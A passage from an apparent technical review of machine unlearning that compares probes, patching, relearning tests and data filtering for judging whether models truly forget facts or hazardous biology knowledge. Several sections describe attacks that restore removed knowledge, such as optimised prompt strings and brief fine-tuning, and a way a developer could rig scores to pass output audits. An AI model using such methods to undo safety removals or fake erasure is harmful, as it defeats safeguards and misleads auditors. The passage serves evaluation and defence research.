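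Yang and Yeung also retrained some models several times to see how much chance affects the results. On 90% of facts, two retrained copies differed by less than about 0.9 nats in the typical family and 2.9 nats in the noisiest. The drops in Kaleem's study are well above both figures, although the facts and the training were different.

Kaleem cites another of Yang and Yeung's figures, −2.82 nats, as the same effect, but it shows the opposite. It is a difference in loss, so a negative value means that the unlearned models predicted the forgotten facts better than a never-taught model would. The figure comes from models that closely matched the retrained model on the wordings used in training but still recalled the facts on new wordings.

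Over-suppression shows that someone has tampered with an answer, but not whether the model still knows the fact, because a method that erased the fact and then kept lowering the answer's probability would produce the same sign. A developer who expects the test can also avoid it. Yang and Yeung took models that still knew the facts and subtracted a fixed 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers. In 12 of 45 cases, this happened to put the answers close enough to the retrained model's level to pass all their output tests. A developer who adjusted the penalty for each answer would presumably do better.

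Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, put a number on how far outputs and activations can come apart. They consider a direction in the activations to which a model's final step is nearly blind. Moving along it raises the scores of all tokens by almost the same amount, and softmax ignores equal rises. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest departure from an equal rise, let $\mu_S$ be how far the fact $S$ shifts the activations along this direction, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of random noise along it. Under their assumptions,

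$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S).$$

The first expression is the information about the fact in the activations $R$, and the second is the information about it in the next token $Z$ once the prompt $C$ is known. $N$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance if $\mu_S$ follows a bell curve. With a variance of 9, noise of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the activations carry at least 1.15 nats about the fact and the output at most 0.0009. The theorem applies only if the model's final step is insensitive to some direction in the activations. A language model usually has far more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its activations, so there need not be such a direction, but unlearning might create one.

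### From "decodable" to "known"

A probe that recovers forgotten information from a model doesn't prove that the model retained it, as experiments on image classifiers show. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made classifiers forget one class of pictures, then trained a linear probe on their last-layer activations, using labelled pictures of all classes. All the models in the table except the original named the forgotten class at most 1.2 percent of the time. The table gives the probe's accuracy on that class, in percent.

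| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 60.8 |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4 | 85.2 | 46.4 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 58.0 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 55.6 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 58.0 |

The probe scored above chance on every model, including the retrained model, which had never seen the class, so an above-chance score doesn't show that a model retains knowledge of the class. The probe scored higher after unlearning than on the retrained model for all four methods on Tiny-ImageNet, two on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100, where it scored higher on the retrained model than on the original. The retrained model's score ranged from 46 to 85 percent across the three datasets, so each experiment needs its own control.

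The probe does so well on retrained models because its labelled pictures teach it which general features, such as wings or wheels, go with the class. But nothing a model learns about other people reveals Tarn's birth city, and in Kaleem's study the probe never trained on the person it was tested on. On the Qwen3 model that was never taught the facts, its accuracy was 10 percent, close to the 8.3 percent expected from guessing. So if a probe tested this way can decode an arbitrary fact, the model probably learned that fact from the data.

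Gao and colleagues also trained only the final classifier, leaving the features unchanged. On CIFAR-10, most methods still cut accuracy on a single forgotten class to zero while keeping accuracy on the other classes at 93 percent or more. The forgotten class could certainly still be decoded from the features in this case, but a high probe score alone still doesn't establish that a model has hidden knowledge.

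The steering experiments by Jang and colleagues fail the same control more clearly. They tested twelve methods on a vision model that was pretrained on a very large image collection and then trained on ten classes. One method was to return to the pretrained model and retrain it without the forgotten class. The table shows percent accuracy on the forgotten class before steering and after steering at layer 8, 9 or 10.

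| Method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | ImageNette, before | ImageNette, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 95.7 / 99.6 / 99.4 | 0 | 43.4 / 84.8 / 99.0 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 95.9 |
| SalUn | 0 | 63.3 / 72.8 / 96.3 | 0 | 33.2 / 97.1 / 100 |
| Bad-T | 9.5 | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0 | 0.2 | 2.9 / 7.4 / 1.2 |
| EU-K | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Jang and colleagues infer that most methods only suppress the class, and that even retraining leaves features from the earlier, larger collection. They may be right, but steering also adds the original model's own signal for the class, amplified up to tenfold, so some of what comes back was never in the unlearned model. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model recovered more fully than the SalUn model did. Recovery under steering therefore cannot show that a method failed to remove what the model learned from the deleted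 pictures.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) report a better-controlled result in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They measured how much a language model's activations reveal about whether a question belongs to the forget set. They split this information into a part found only in the original model, which they count as unlearned, and a part shared by the original and unlearned models, which they call residual knowledge. To estimate the shared part, they trained one linear probe on each model and pushed the two probes to agree.

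An eight-billion-parameter Llama model had 0.41 bits of residual knowledge about the TOFU benchmark's fictitious authors after gradient ascent, 0.32 after gradient difference, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the data had 0.002, so general features do not explain the higher values in the unlearned models. Models with more residual knowledge were also easier to attack by fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71 in three model families.

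The exact figures are less reliable. The unlearned and residual parts should add up to everything the original model's activations reveal, which can't depend on the unlearning method applied afterwards. For the Llama model, however, they add up to 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU. This error is as large as many of the differences between methods. The audit also measures only whether the activations show that a question belongs to the deleted material. They might show this for a question about Tarn without encoding Oslo.

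Patching gives better evidence than a probe that a model knows an answer, and not just that the answer can be decoded from its activations, because patching doesn't train a new classifier that could supply the answer. A low erasure score means that the original model's upper layers can still produce the answer from the unlearned model's activations. Lee and colleagues checked the scale with one-billion-weight Llama models that had never seen 10, 50 or 100 percent of the forget set, which scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00 respectively. A model trained to reply "I don't know" scored only 0.08 overall. It scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but under 0.05 on names, titles and other details, so refusal training had left its knowledge of those details almost intact.

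### From "not decodable" to "gone"

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be in a form that the tool cannot detect. Suppose a model represents Oslo by giving two activations the same sign and Lima by giving them opposite signs, with positive and negative values equally common. Each activation then averages zero for both cities, so a linear probe trained in the usual way, by minimizing prediction loss, does no better than chance. But the sign of the two activations' product identifies the city. The erasure method LEACE guarantees only that linear probes will fail, so information may remain in a nonlinear form like this one.

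The logit lens can also fail when unlearning has rotated or shifted the activations, because it reads every layer with the final layer's conversion step. In Lee and colleagues' example, a model had unlearned the answer "historical fiction". Scored in the same way as patching, from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased), the lens gave 0.80 and showed complete erasure throughout the middle layers. Patching gave 0.21, because the original model's later layers could still decode the shifted activations.

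In a similar case, Takashiro and colleagues trained only the last layer of a Llama model. The layers below it did not change, so they cannot have lost the right answers. Yet a lens-based score for how often the right answer ranked first in the intermediate layers was 0.00, which the researchers call an aggressive form of forgetting.

More powerful probes can recover information that linear probes miss. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a copy of the model's final step on each layer's activations, using some of the forgotten questions, and then used it to generate full answers to the others. When asked for the year of a stag party mentioned in the MUSE news articles, models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the probes at layer 28 all gave the correct year, 2005. The generative probes also recovered a good deal from RMU, which had looked robust to linear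 probes in earlier work. They need the same never-taught control as linear probes, since a trained decoder can also learn which answers are likely.

A high erasure score from patching doesn't prove removal either. Activations that unlearning has scrambled will disrupt the original model just as activations without the fact do, and because the score is capped at 1, it doesn't show any extra disruption. Jang and colleagues' one complete success, EU-K, has the same weakness. EU-K resets some of the layers, and steering never brought the forgotten class back. But the reset layers may have lost the ability to read the features that steering inserts, whether or not the class is still encoded in the layers below.

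RMU illustrates the risk of relying on one kind of search. It left the least residual knowledge in Goel and colleagues' audit, and Kaleem's probes could not distinguish an RMU model from one that was never taught the facts. Yet the logit lens still recovered part of the answer from the model's middle layers, and the model relearned the facts faster than any of the NPO models. If fast relearning is a sign of stored knowledge, which some researchers dispute, then neither linear test detected that knowledge.

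## What fast relearning shows

Many researchers treat fast relearning as a sign that an unlearned model still holds the information. If one model needs 200 training steps to learn that Mirela Tarn was born in Oslo and another needs only ten, the faster model presumably started with something the slower one lacked. Psychologists make the same inference about people who relearn something quickly, and they call the reduction in effort "savings".

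A model may relearn an erased fact quickly because it started with some advantage other than knowing the fact, or because the retraining itself taught it the answer. Retraining can also teach the answer format, making the model better at picking a letter from A to D whatever the subject. And it can stop the model from refusing to answer, which raises its score on four-option questions from 0 to about 25 percent through guessing alone.

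Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the number of relearning steps means little by itself. If an answer returns after a hundred steps, that number doesn't establish whether unlearning had hidden the information or removed it. Some methods also aim to slow further training, which would lengthen relearning without removing any information.

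### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

Deeb and Roger split the facts to be unlearned into two groups so that retraining does not simply re-teach the facts being tested. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on one, and test it on the other. They look for facts that reveal nothing about each other. Knowing that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975, for example, does not help anyone work out when the arcade game Pac-Man came out. If accuracy on the untrained group rises well above guessing, the retraining cannot have taught those answers, so it must have undone something that was blocking retrieval of both groups.

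The test estimates whether the weights still depend on the answer. With $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the correct answer, Deeb and Roger define complete removal as

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. After complete removal, the unlearned weights would look the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training.

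The tests mainly used a Llama model with eight billion weights and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from many academic subjects, and WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. In each run, the model was retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The main results cover models that had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on retained material.

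Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method on all three sets. Correct guesses inflate the rate somewhat. If the original model scored 80 percent, a model that knew nothing would score 25 percent by guessing and have a recovery rate of 31 percent. But if that 25 percent were subtracted from both models' scores, a recovery rate of 88 percent would still be more than 80 percent. This is strong evidence that these methods, as of 2024, left knowledge hidden in the model.

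The result was different for the random birth years of invented people, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. After unlearning with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned any of these birth years, and its accuracy on the people left out of the retraining was at most 31.2 percent. If the original model scored close to 100 percent, the two results are nearly the same, so these methods may have removed most of the birth years. The recovery rate after RMU was still high.

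An earlier version of the study had reported successful recovery on the birthdays too. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find that some names appeared twice with different birth years. Once they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for the gradient difference and wrong answers methods. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, unlearning would look more robust on benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports evidence consistent with this. In models that handle both images and text, knowledge from pretraining faded more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge, on average across eight unlearning methods.

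Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can find facts known to be hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the upper half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on some of the birthdays brought it back to 83 percent on the others. The test could still miss facts that are hidden one by one in different places, because unblocking some would not unblock the rest. Successful recovery is therefore stronger evidence that facts remain than failed recovery is that they were erased.

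### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many recovery tests add information to the model and then count it as information the model had kept. One result they question comes from Łucki and colleagues. A model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9 percent on the WMDP biology questions. After further training on only five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4 percent, close to its score of 64.4 percent before unlearning.

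To see whether retained data can teach forgotten facts, Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each fictitious author. They trained Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge of the authors. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental patterns that the authors share, but practice with the format may also have contributed. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered memory.

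Prompts can also carry information. One kind of attack searches for a 100-token string that, when placed before a question, makes an unlearned model answer it. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold about $100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500$ bits. Specifying the right option for 55 percent of 1,300 four-option questions takes about $1{,}300\times2\times0.55=1{,}430$ bits. The string could therefore hold all the answers the attack seemed to recover.

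A string that has room for the answers does not necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues had optimised theirs on fewer than ten questions, which could not reveal the answers to the rest. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that model to find a string. Putting this string before the questions raised the accuracy of the original model, as it was before this training, from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The string may have carried answers from the model that had memorised them, or it may have helped the original model use information it already had. Testing a string found with a model that had not been trained on the answers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

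Their other objection is that results change with the task. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model using multiple-choice questions and another using running text, then retrained each on retained material in both forms. The models tended to recover with fewer examples when the retraining material had the same form as the unlearning material. The scoring method also mattered. With the 100-token string, an unlearned model picked the right letter for 53.9 percent of the biology questions but gave the right answer in its own words for only 26.3 percent. Further training also restored letter choices much better than it restored the probability of the answers' text, especially after NPO.

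Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information as possible to the model and should cover the ways people will use it. They want testers to state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add, and to report how much the model reveals in each format. They also suggest testing whether the model has memorised a text by looking for a much shorter prompt that makes the model reproduce it. Finding such a prompt would be strong evidence that the text is still in the model, but failing to find one would be inconclusive.

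These objections weaken many reported recoveries, but they don't show that unlearning worked. Five retained examples cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so re-teaching is a poor explanation for the rise from 29.9 to 62.4 percent. The examples could have restored the model's tendency to answer with a letter, but a model without the relevant knowledge would then mostly guess. The objections are stronger when the retraining set is large, the facts share patterns, or the tester reports only one format.

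### Shared topic or shared sentence form

Fine-tuning on harmless text can bring back forgotten material that the text does not contain. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, that tests whether this recovery depends on the text's topic. They fine-tuned unlearned models on text closely related to the forgotten subject, on loosely related text, or on "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. For Harry Potter, the closely related text described the character and the loosely related text was about wizards and magic. The table gives the results for NPO, measured as word overlap with the original model's answers.

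| Forgotten material | Before retraining | Close topic | Looser topic | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning recovers more unlearned information when the training text is closer to the unlearned topic. The results for famous people fit this less well, since text about car brands recovered as much as text about films and celebrities.

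In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the comparison had given longer texts more training steps, because Hu and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes over each of the three texts. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when they stopped. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score from each run, most of the advantage of close topics disappeared. On Harry Potter, even training on the filler recovered about as much as training on the other texts.

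They then compared topic with sentence form directly. They made a Llama model forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a birthplace and birth date. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. To measure how alike two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are, they used

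$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

With all three unlearning methods, training on questions about different authors recovered more names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on different authors brought names back within a few updates, while training on the same authors brought back none. This is surprising because questions about the same authors can contain the names the model has to produce. The questions about different authors did not contain those names, and a model that had never learned a name would be very unlikely to guess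 it in full, so re-teaching cannot explain the recovery.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues attribute the effect to the stock phrases that began all the answers, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning raised the prediction loss more on the phrase than on the name. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name too. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the two losses rose about equally. After 50 steps of this unlearning, training on other authors no longer restored the names.

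The experiment is good evidence that sentence form matters when the forgotten questions are nearly identical, but it does not rule out an effect of topic. The questions about the same authors went from name to detail, while the test went from detail to name, so the two sets differed in direction as well as in topic and form. The evidence from BLUR's own texts is also thin, because their average similarity to the test questions ranged only from 0.18 to 0.22. The main consequence for testers is that retraining in the wrong form can leave a block in place and make hidden information look erased.

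### Fast suppression and slow internal change

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (November 2026) offer an explanation of why models so often retain information that no longer appears in their output. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand by, for example, six interchangeable rules. They then continued training on sequences that used only three of the six. This further training did not directly penalise the three deleted rules.

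The deleted rules' share of the models' output soon fell from one half to nearly zero. But when a deleted rule appeared in the input, the models still treated it as equivalent to the rules they had kept and could use it to predict what came next. This ability declined only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate $\eta$. If every step pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the distance is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a fixed distance is therefore

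$$t_{\text{steady}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

Suppression followed the steady pattern and internal change followed the random one, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make suppression take ten times as long and internal change a hundred times as long. In a further test, Luo and colleagues stopped lowering the probability of any token that was already very unlikely. The models' internal representations decayed at the same pace, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

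To measure relearning, they took copies of a model from different points in this second training and trained each copy on the full grammar again. They counted the training steps each copy needed before the deleted rules made up 45 percent of its output. In the full grammar, those rules make up 50 percent. For comparison, they also trained the same kind of network on the full grammar from random weights. The grammar had four levels, from pairs of neighbouring tokens at the bottom to the structure of the whole sequence at the top.

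Copies taken after suppression but before the internal change relearned the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them. In the last copy, only the top level still had this advantage. The bottom level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also slowed down while a linear probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. Relearning speed is therefore not proof that a fact was erased or that it is still stored.

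Comparing the fine-tuned network with one that starts from random weights can overstate how much of the deleted rules it retained, because the new network had to learn the whole grammar, including rules the fine-tuned one could already apply. A comparison with a network trained only on the kept rules would show more clearly how much of the advantage came from the deleted ones. The relearning results also come from a single random seed.

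Luo and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. Before they deteriorated, the model recovered French almost at once when French text was added again. Luo and colleagues suggest that many unlearned models are in this intermediate state, where outputs have changed but representations are mostly intact. That is plausible for short unlearning runs, although gradient ascent and NPO train directly against the forgotten material, while Luo and colleagues' training only left French out.

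### What a controlled relearning test needs

The most important control is a model that never learned the information and goes through the same retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained a model that had the knowledge until its outputs closely matched those of a never-taught model. When both were trained on the forget set, the model with the earlier knowledge learned it significantly faster. Because the two models' outputs were similar at the start, a broken refusal is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Kaleem, using held-out people, also found faster relearning than in a never-taught model after both NPO and RMU.

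The control can also show that an apparent recovery may not depend on retained information. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, retrained only the final layer of image classifiers, using artificial activations instead of images. Classifiers treated with several unlearning methods recovered the forgotten class, but only some recovered it more than a classifier retrained without that class. For the others, features learned from the remaining classes could account for the recovery. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) also compares unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones, and reports that those treated with one method relearned much sooner than the retrained classifiers.

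In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) compared a language model taught invented facts with closely matched controls. One invented fact was that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. In one control, the model saw both words just as often but never together. In another, it learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained all versions on about 3,000 new facts until the old ones were partly forgotten.

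Relearning a forgotten fact took about 0.7 fewer updates than the roughly four needed to learn a new one, a saving of 18 percent. Having previously learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the saving. The models that had learned the right fact still favoured it slightly before relearning began, but the saving remained after adjusting for this. The study covers only ordinary forgetting in one model, but it suggests that the saving due to one particular fact can be much smaller than the recoveries in other tests.

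Zhou also found that models with the same history but different random seeds differed by more than the margin set in advance for calling two histories equivalent. A tester therefore needs several never-taught models to see how much results vary by chance. The unlearned and never-taught models should also have the same retraining budget, including the number of steps and the number of learning rates tried. If the tester reports the best of 36 runs for the unlearned model but a single run for the never-taught model, luck alone will favour the unlearned model.

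Suppose a developer makes a model forget the birth cities of 400 invented people. A tester retrains it on 200 of them with four-option questions, then tests it on the other 200. The tester retrains the original model and a model that was never taught the cities in the same way, and also asks all three models for the cities without giving options. The accuracies, in percent, are invented for illustration.

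| Model | Options, before | Options, after | No options, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| Unlearned | 3 | 55 | 14 |
| Never taught | 24 | 33 | 8 |

After retraining, the never-taught model reached 33 percent, perhaps because some names hint at a nationality, and the unlearned model reached 55 percent. The 22-point difference is the evidence of memory. The difference in gains is larger, at 43 points (52 for the unlearned model and 9 for the never-taught model), but much of it comes from the unlearned model no longer refusing. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a similar point about gains from different starting levels, and compares methods at nearly equal accuracy before retraining.

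To estimate how many cities the unlearned model still knows, assume that it knows a share $k$ of them and does as well as the never-taught model on the rest. If $a$ is its accuracy and $g$ is the never-taught model's, then

$$a=k+(1-k)g,\qquad k=\frac{a-g}{1-g}=\frac{0.55-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx0.33.$$

The same calculation gives 0.85 for the original model, so the unlearned model recovered about 39 percent of the original's knowledge. Dividing 55 by 90, as in Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, would give 61 percent.

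With 200 people per test, the 22-point difference on multiple-choice questions has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without options, the difference is only 6 points, with a margin of about 6. The tester can conclude that the unlearned model still has information that helps it pick the right city from the options, but the tester has only weak evidence that this retraining lets it name the city without them.

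## Whether lasting erasure can be achieved

Most of the unlearning methods described so far adjust a finished model with a short run of further training. Developers can get closer to lasting erasure by preparing for deletion before training starts or by redoing much of the training afterwards. Both options require more resources, and the first cannot be used on a model that already exists.

### Retraining only part of the system

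SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces the computation needed for exact retraining. The developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions. The developer trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice. If the sentence about Mirela Tarn's birth city is in shard 7, the developer returns model 7 to its last checkpoint from before that sentence and continues training without it. The other models were not trained on the sentence, so they don't need retraining.

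More shards make each deletion cheaper but, as Ren and colleagues note, leave the developer with more models to train and maintain. The saving also shrinks when many requests arrive together. If $k$ requests fall at random among $n$ equal shards, the expected share of models that need retraining is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k.$$

With 20 shards, that is 5 percent for one request, 64 percent for 20 requests and 99 percent for 100.

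Sharding also makes a model worse at recalling rare facts. Suppose one of 20 models gives Oslo a probability of 97 percent, while the other 19 were not trained on the sentence and give twelve cities equal probability. The average probability of Oslo is about 13 percent, not far above one in twelve. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes such methods as rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and far more storage. Some later versions attach small trainable parts, called adapters, to one shared model and retrain only the adapters. This takes much less computation, but it cannot delete anything the shared model learned before the adapters were added.

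### Replaying the training run

A developer can also keep a single model and record its training precisely enough to repeat it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logs the random seed, the learning rate and the order of examples for every small batch, and saves checkpoints. To delete an example, the system loads a checkpoint from before the example first appeared and replays the rest of the run, replacing each occurrence of the example with a dummy text that has zero weight.

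The loss has to be a sum over examples for this to work cleanly. With $w_i$ for the weight of example $i$ and $g_i$ for its gradient, each batch contributes

$$\sum_i w_i\,g_i,$$

so setting one weight to zero removes one term and leaves the others alone. If the loss were an average, removing an example could change the divisor and rescale every other contribution.

Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run that also gave the forgotten examples zero weight. The two matched bit for bit in three models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. The match included the optimizer's state, the running averages that affect later training steps. The two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison could miss an error common to both. All the experiments used a single GPU. They continued training models that others had already released, so replay could not remove anything from those models'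 original training.

The time deletion takes depends on when the deleted examples appeared in training. In a small model, deleting examples from late in the run meant replaying 41 percent of the steps. If $m$ examples are scattered at random through a long run, the expected share is about $m/(m+1)$, even with a checkpoint saved just before the first of them. This is half the run for one example and 95 percent for 20. Deleting a random 5 percent of the data from the 2.8-billion-weight model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The log for that model takes up 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

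An exact deletion can still fail an output test. Abdullah X deleted 400 of the 4,000 TOFU questions from a Llama model with a billion weights and computed their truth ratios, which TOFU uses to compare a model with its retrained reference. The largest gap between the distributions before and after deletion was only 0.015, perhaps because the model had hardly learned the facts. The gap between the model after deletion and a publicly available reference model was 0.21, with a p-value of about 0.00000004, which TOFU would score as a clear failure. That reference came from a different training run, so the result is not evidence against the deletion.

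### Leaving the data out from the start

For dangerous knowledge, a developer can often name the subject before training and filter it out of the data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with language models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They searched every document for terms taken from the WMDP biology papers. Their strong filter removed any document with at least two of them, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the last training stage to a small classifier, which put about half of them back. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

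The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP biology questions asked without answer options, they scored near chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models protected after training, whose safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on dangerous text much as RMU does.

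This is the best evidence so far that a fairly large model can durably lack a body of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to find good training data harder to obtain than extra training steps, noting that the WMDP collection cost over $200,000 to build. They also tried adding false biology documents to the training data, but this often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them.

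Filtering whole documents discards harmless text and misses short dangerous passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore hid individual tokens during training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a news report about Syria, for example, their filter can hide the sentences about a parasitic disease and leave the rest. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo RMU, and 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering as to undo RMU.

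A linear probe separated medical from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, so recognising a subject is weak evidence of knowing much about it. This ability also made the filtered models easier to control. After the same refusal training, the model with hidden tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one.

Filtering is also the method with the clearest record of use in deployed models. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

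### Suppression on top of filtering

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and also trained against the most clearly medical ones, taking one step of gradient ascent on them after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens this took.

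| Method | 113M weights | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Restoring the largest model took 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression had little effect on general text. Even so, the 2.09 million tokens needed were only 0.01 percent of what the model had been trained on, and no method in the table prevented restoration.

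Here, 100,000 tokens could undo document filtering, while 305 million had not been enough in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with questions about facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of scientific papers. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered and unfiltered models had both learned from educational web pages, so fine-tuning on PubMed probably taught the filtered model the style of scientific papers well before it taught much medicine. On medical questions, the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones after a much longer attack.

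Suppression slowed relearning by making the model harder to retrain, not by erasing more information. Filtering had already kept most of the medical text out of the model's training data.

### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

If nobody filtered the training data, a developer can unlearn first and then train a new network to imitate the unlearned model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested this by trying to remove Korean from models of 100 million weights that had learned English and Korean, and multiplication and division from others that had learned arithmetic.

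The experiments began with the finding described earlier, that a model trained to imitate a never-taught model still relearns quickly. The loss function helps to explain why. If the never-taught model gives token $j$ the probability $p_j$, and the model imitating it gives $q_j$, the imitation loss pushes on that token's score $z_j$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=q_j-p_j.$$

Once the two models' outputs agree, this difference is zero and training stops changing the weights. A model that knows Korean can reach that point by altering a few late steps in its calculation, and training then does nothing to remove the Korean it still encodes. The researchers also trained a network on the same outputs starting from random weights, which encode no Korean. That network relearned Korean about as slowly as the never-taught model.

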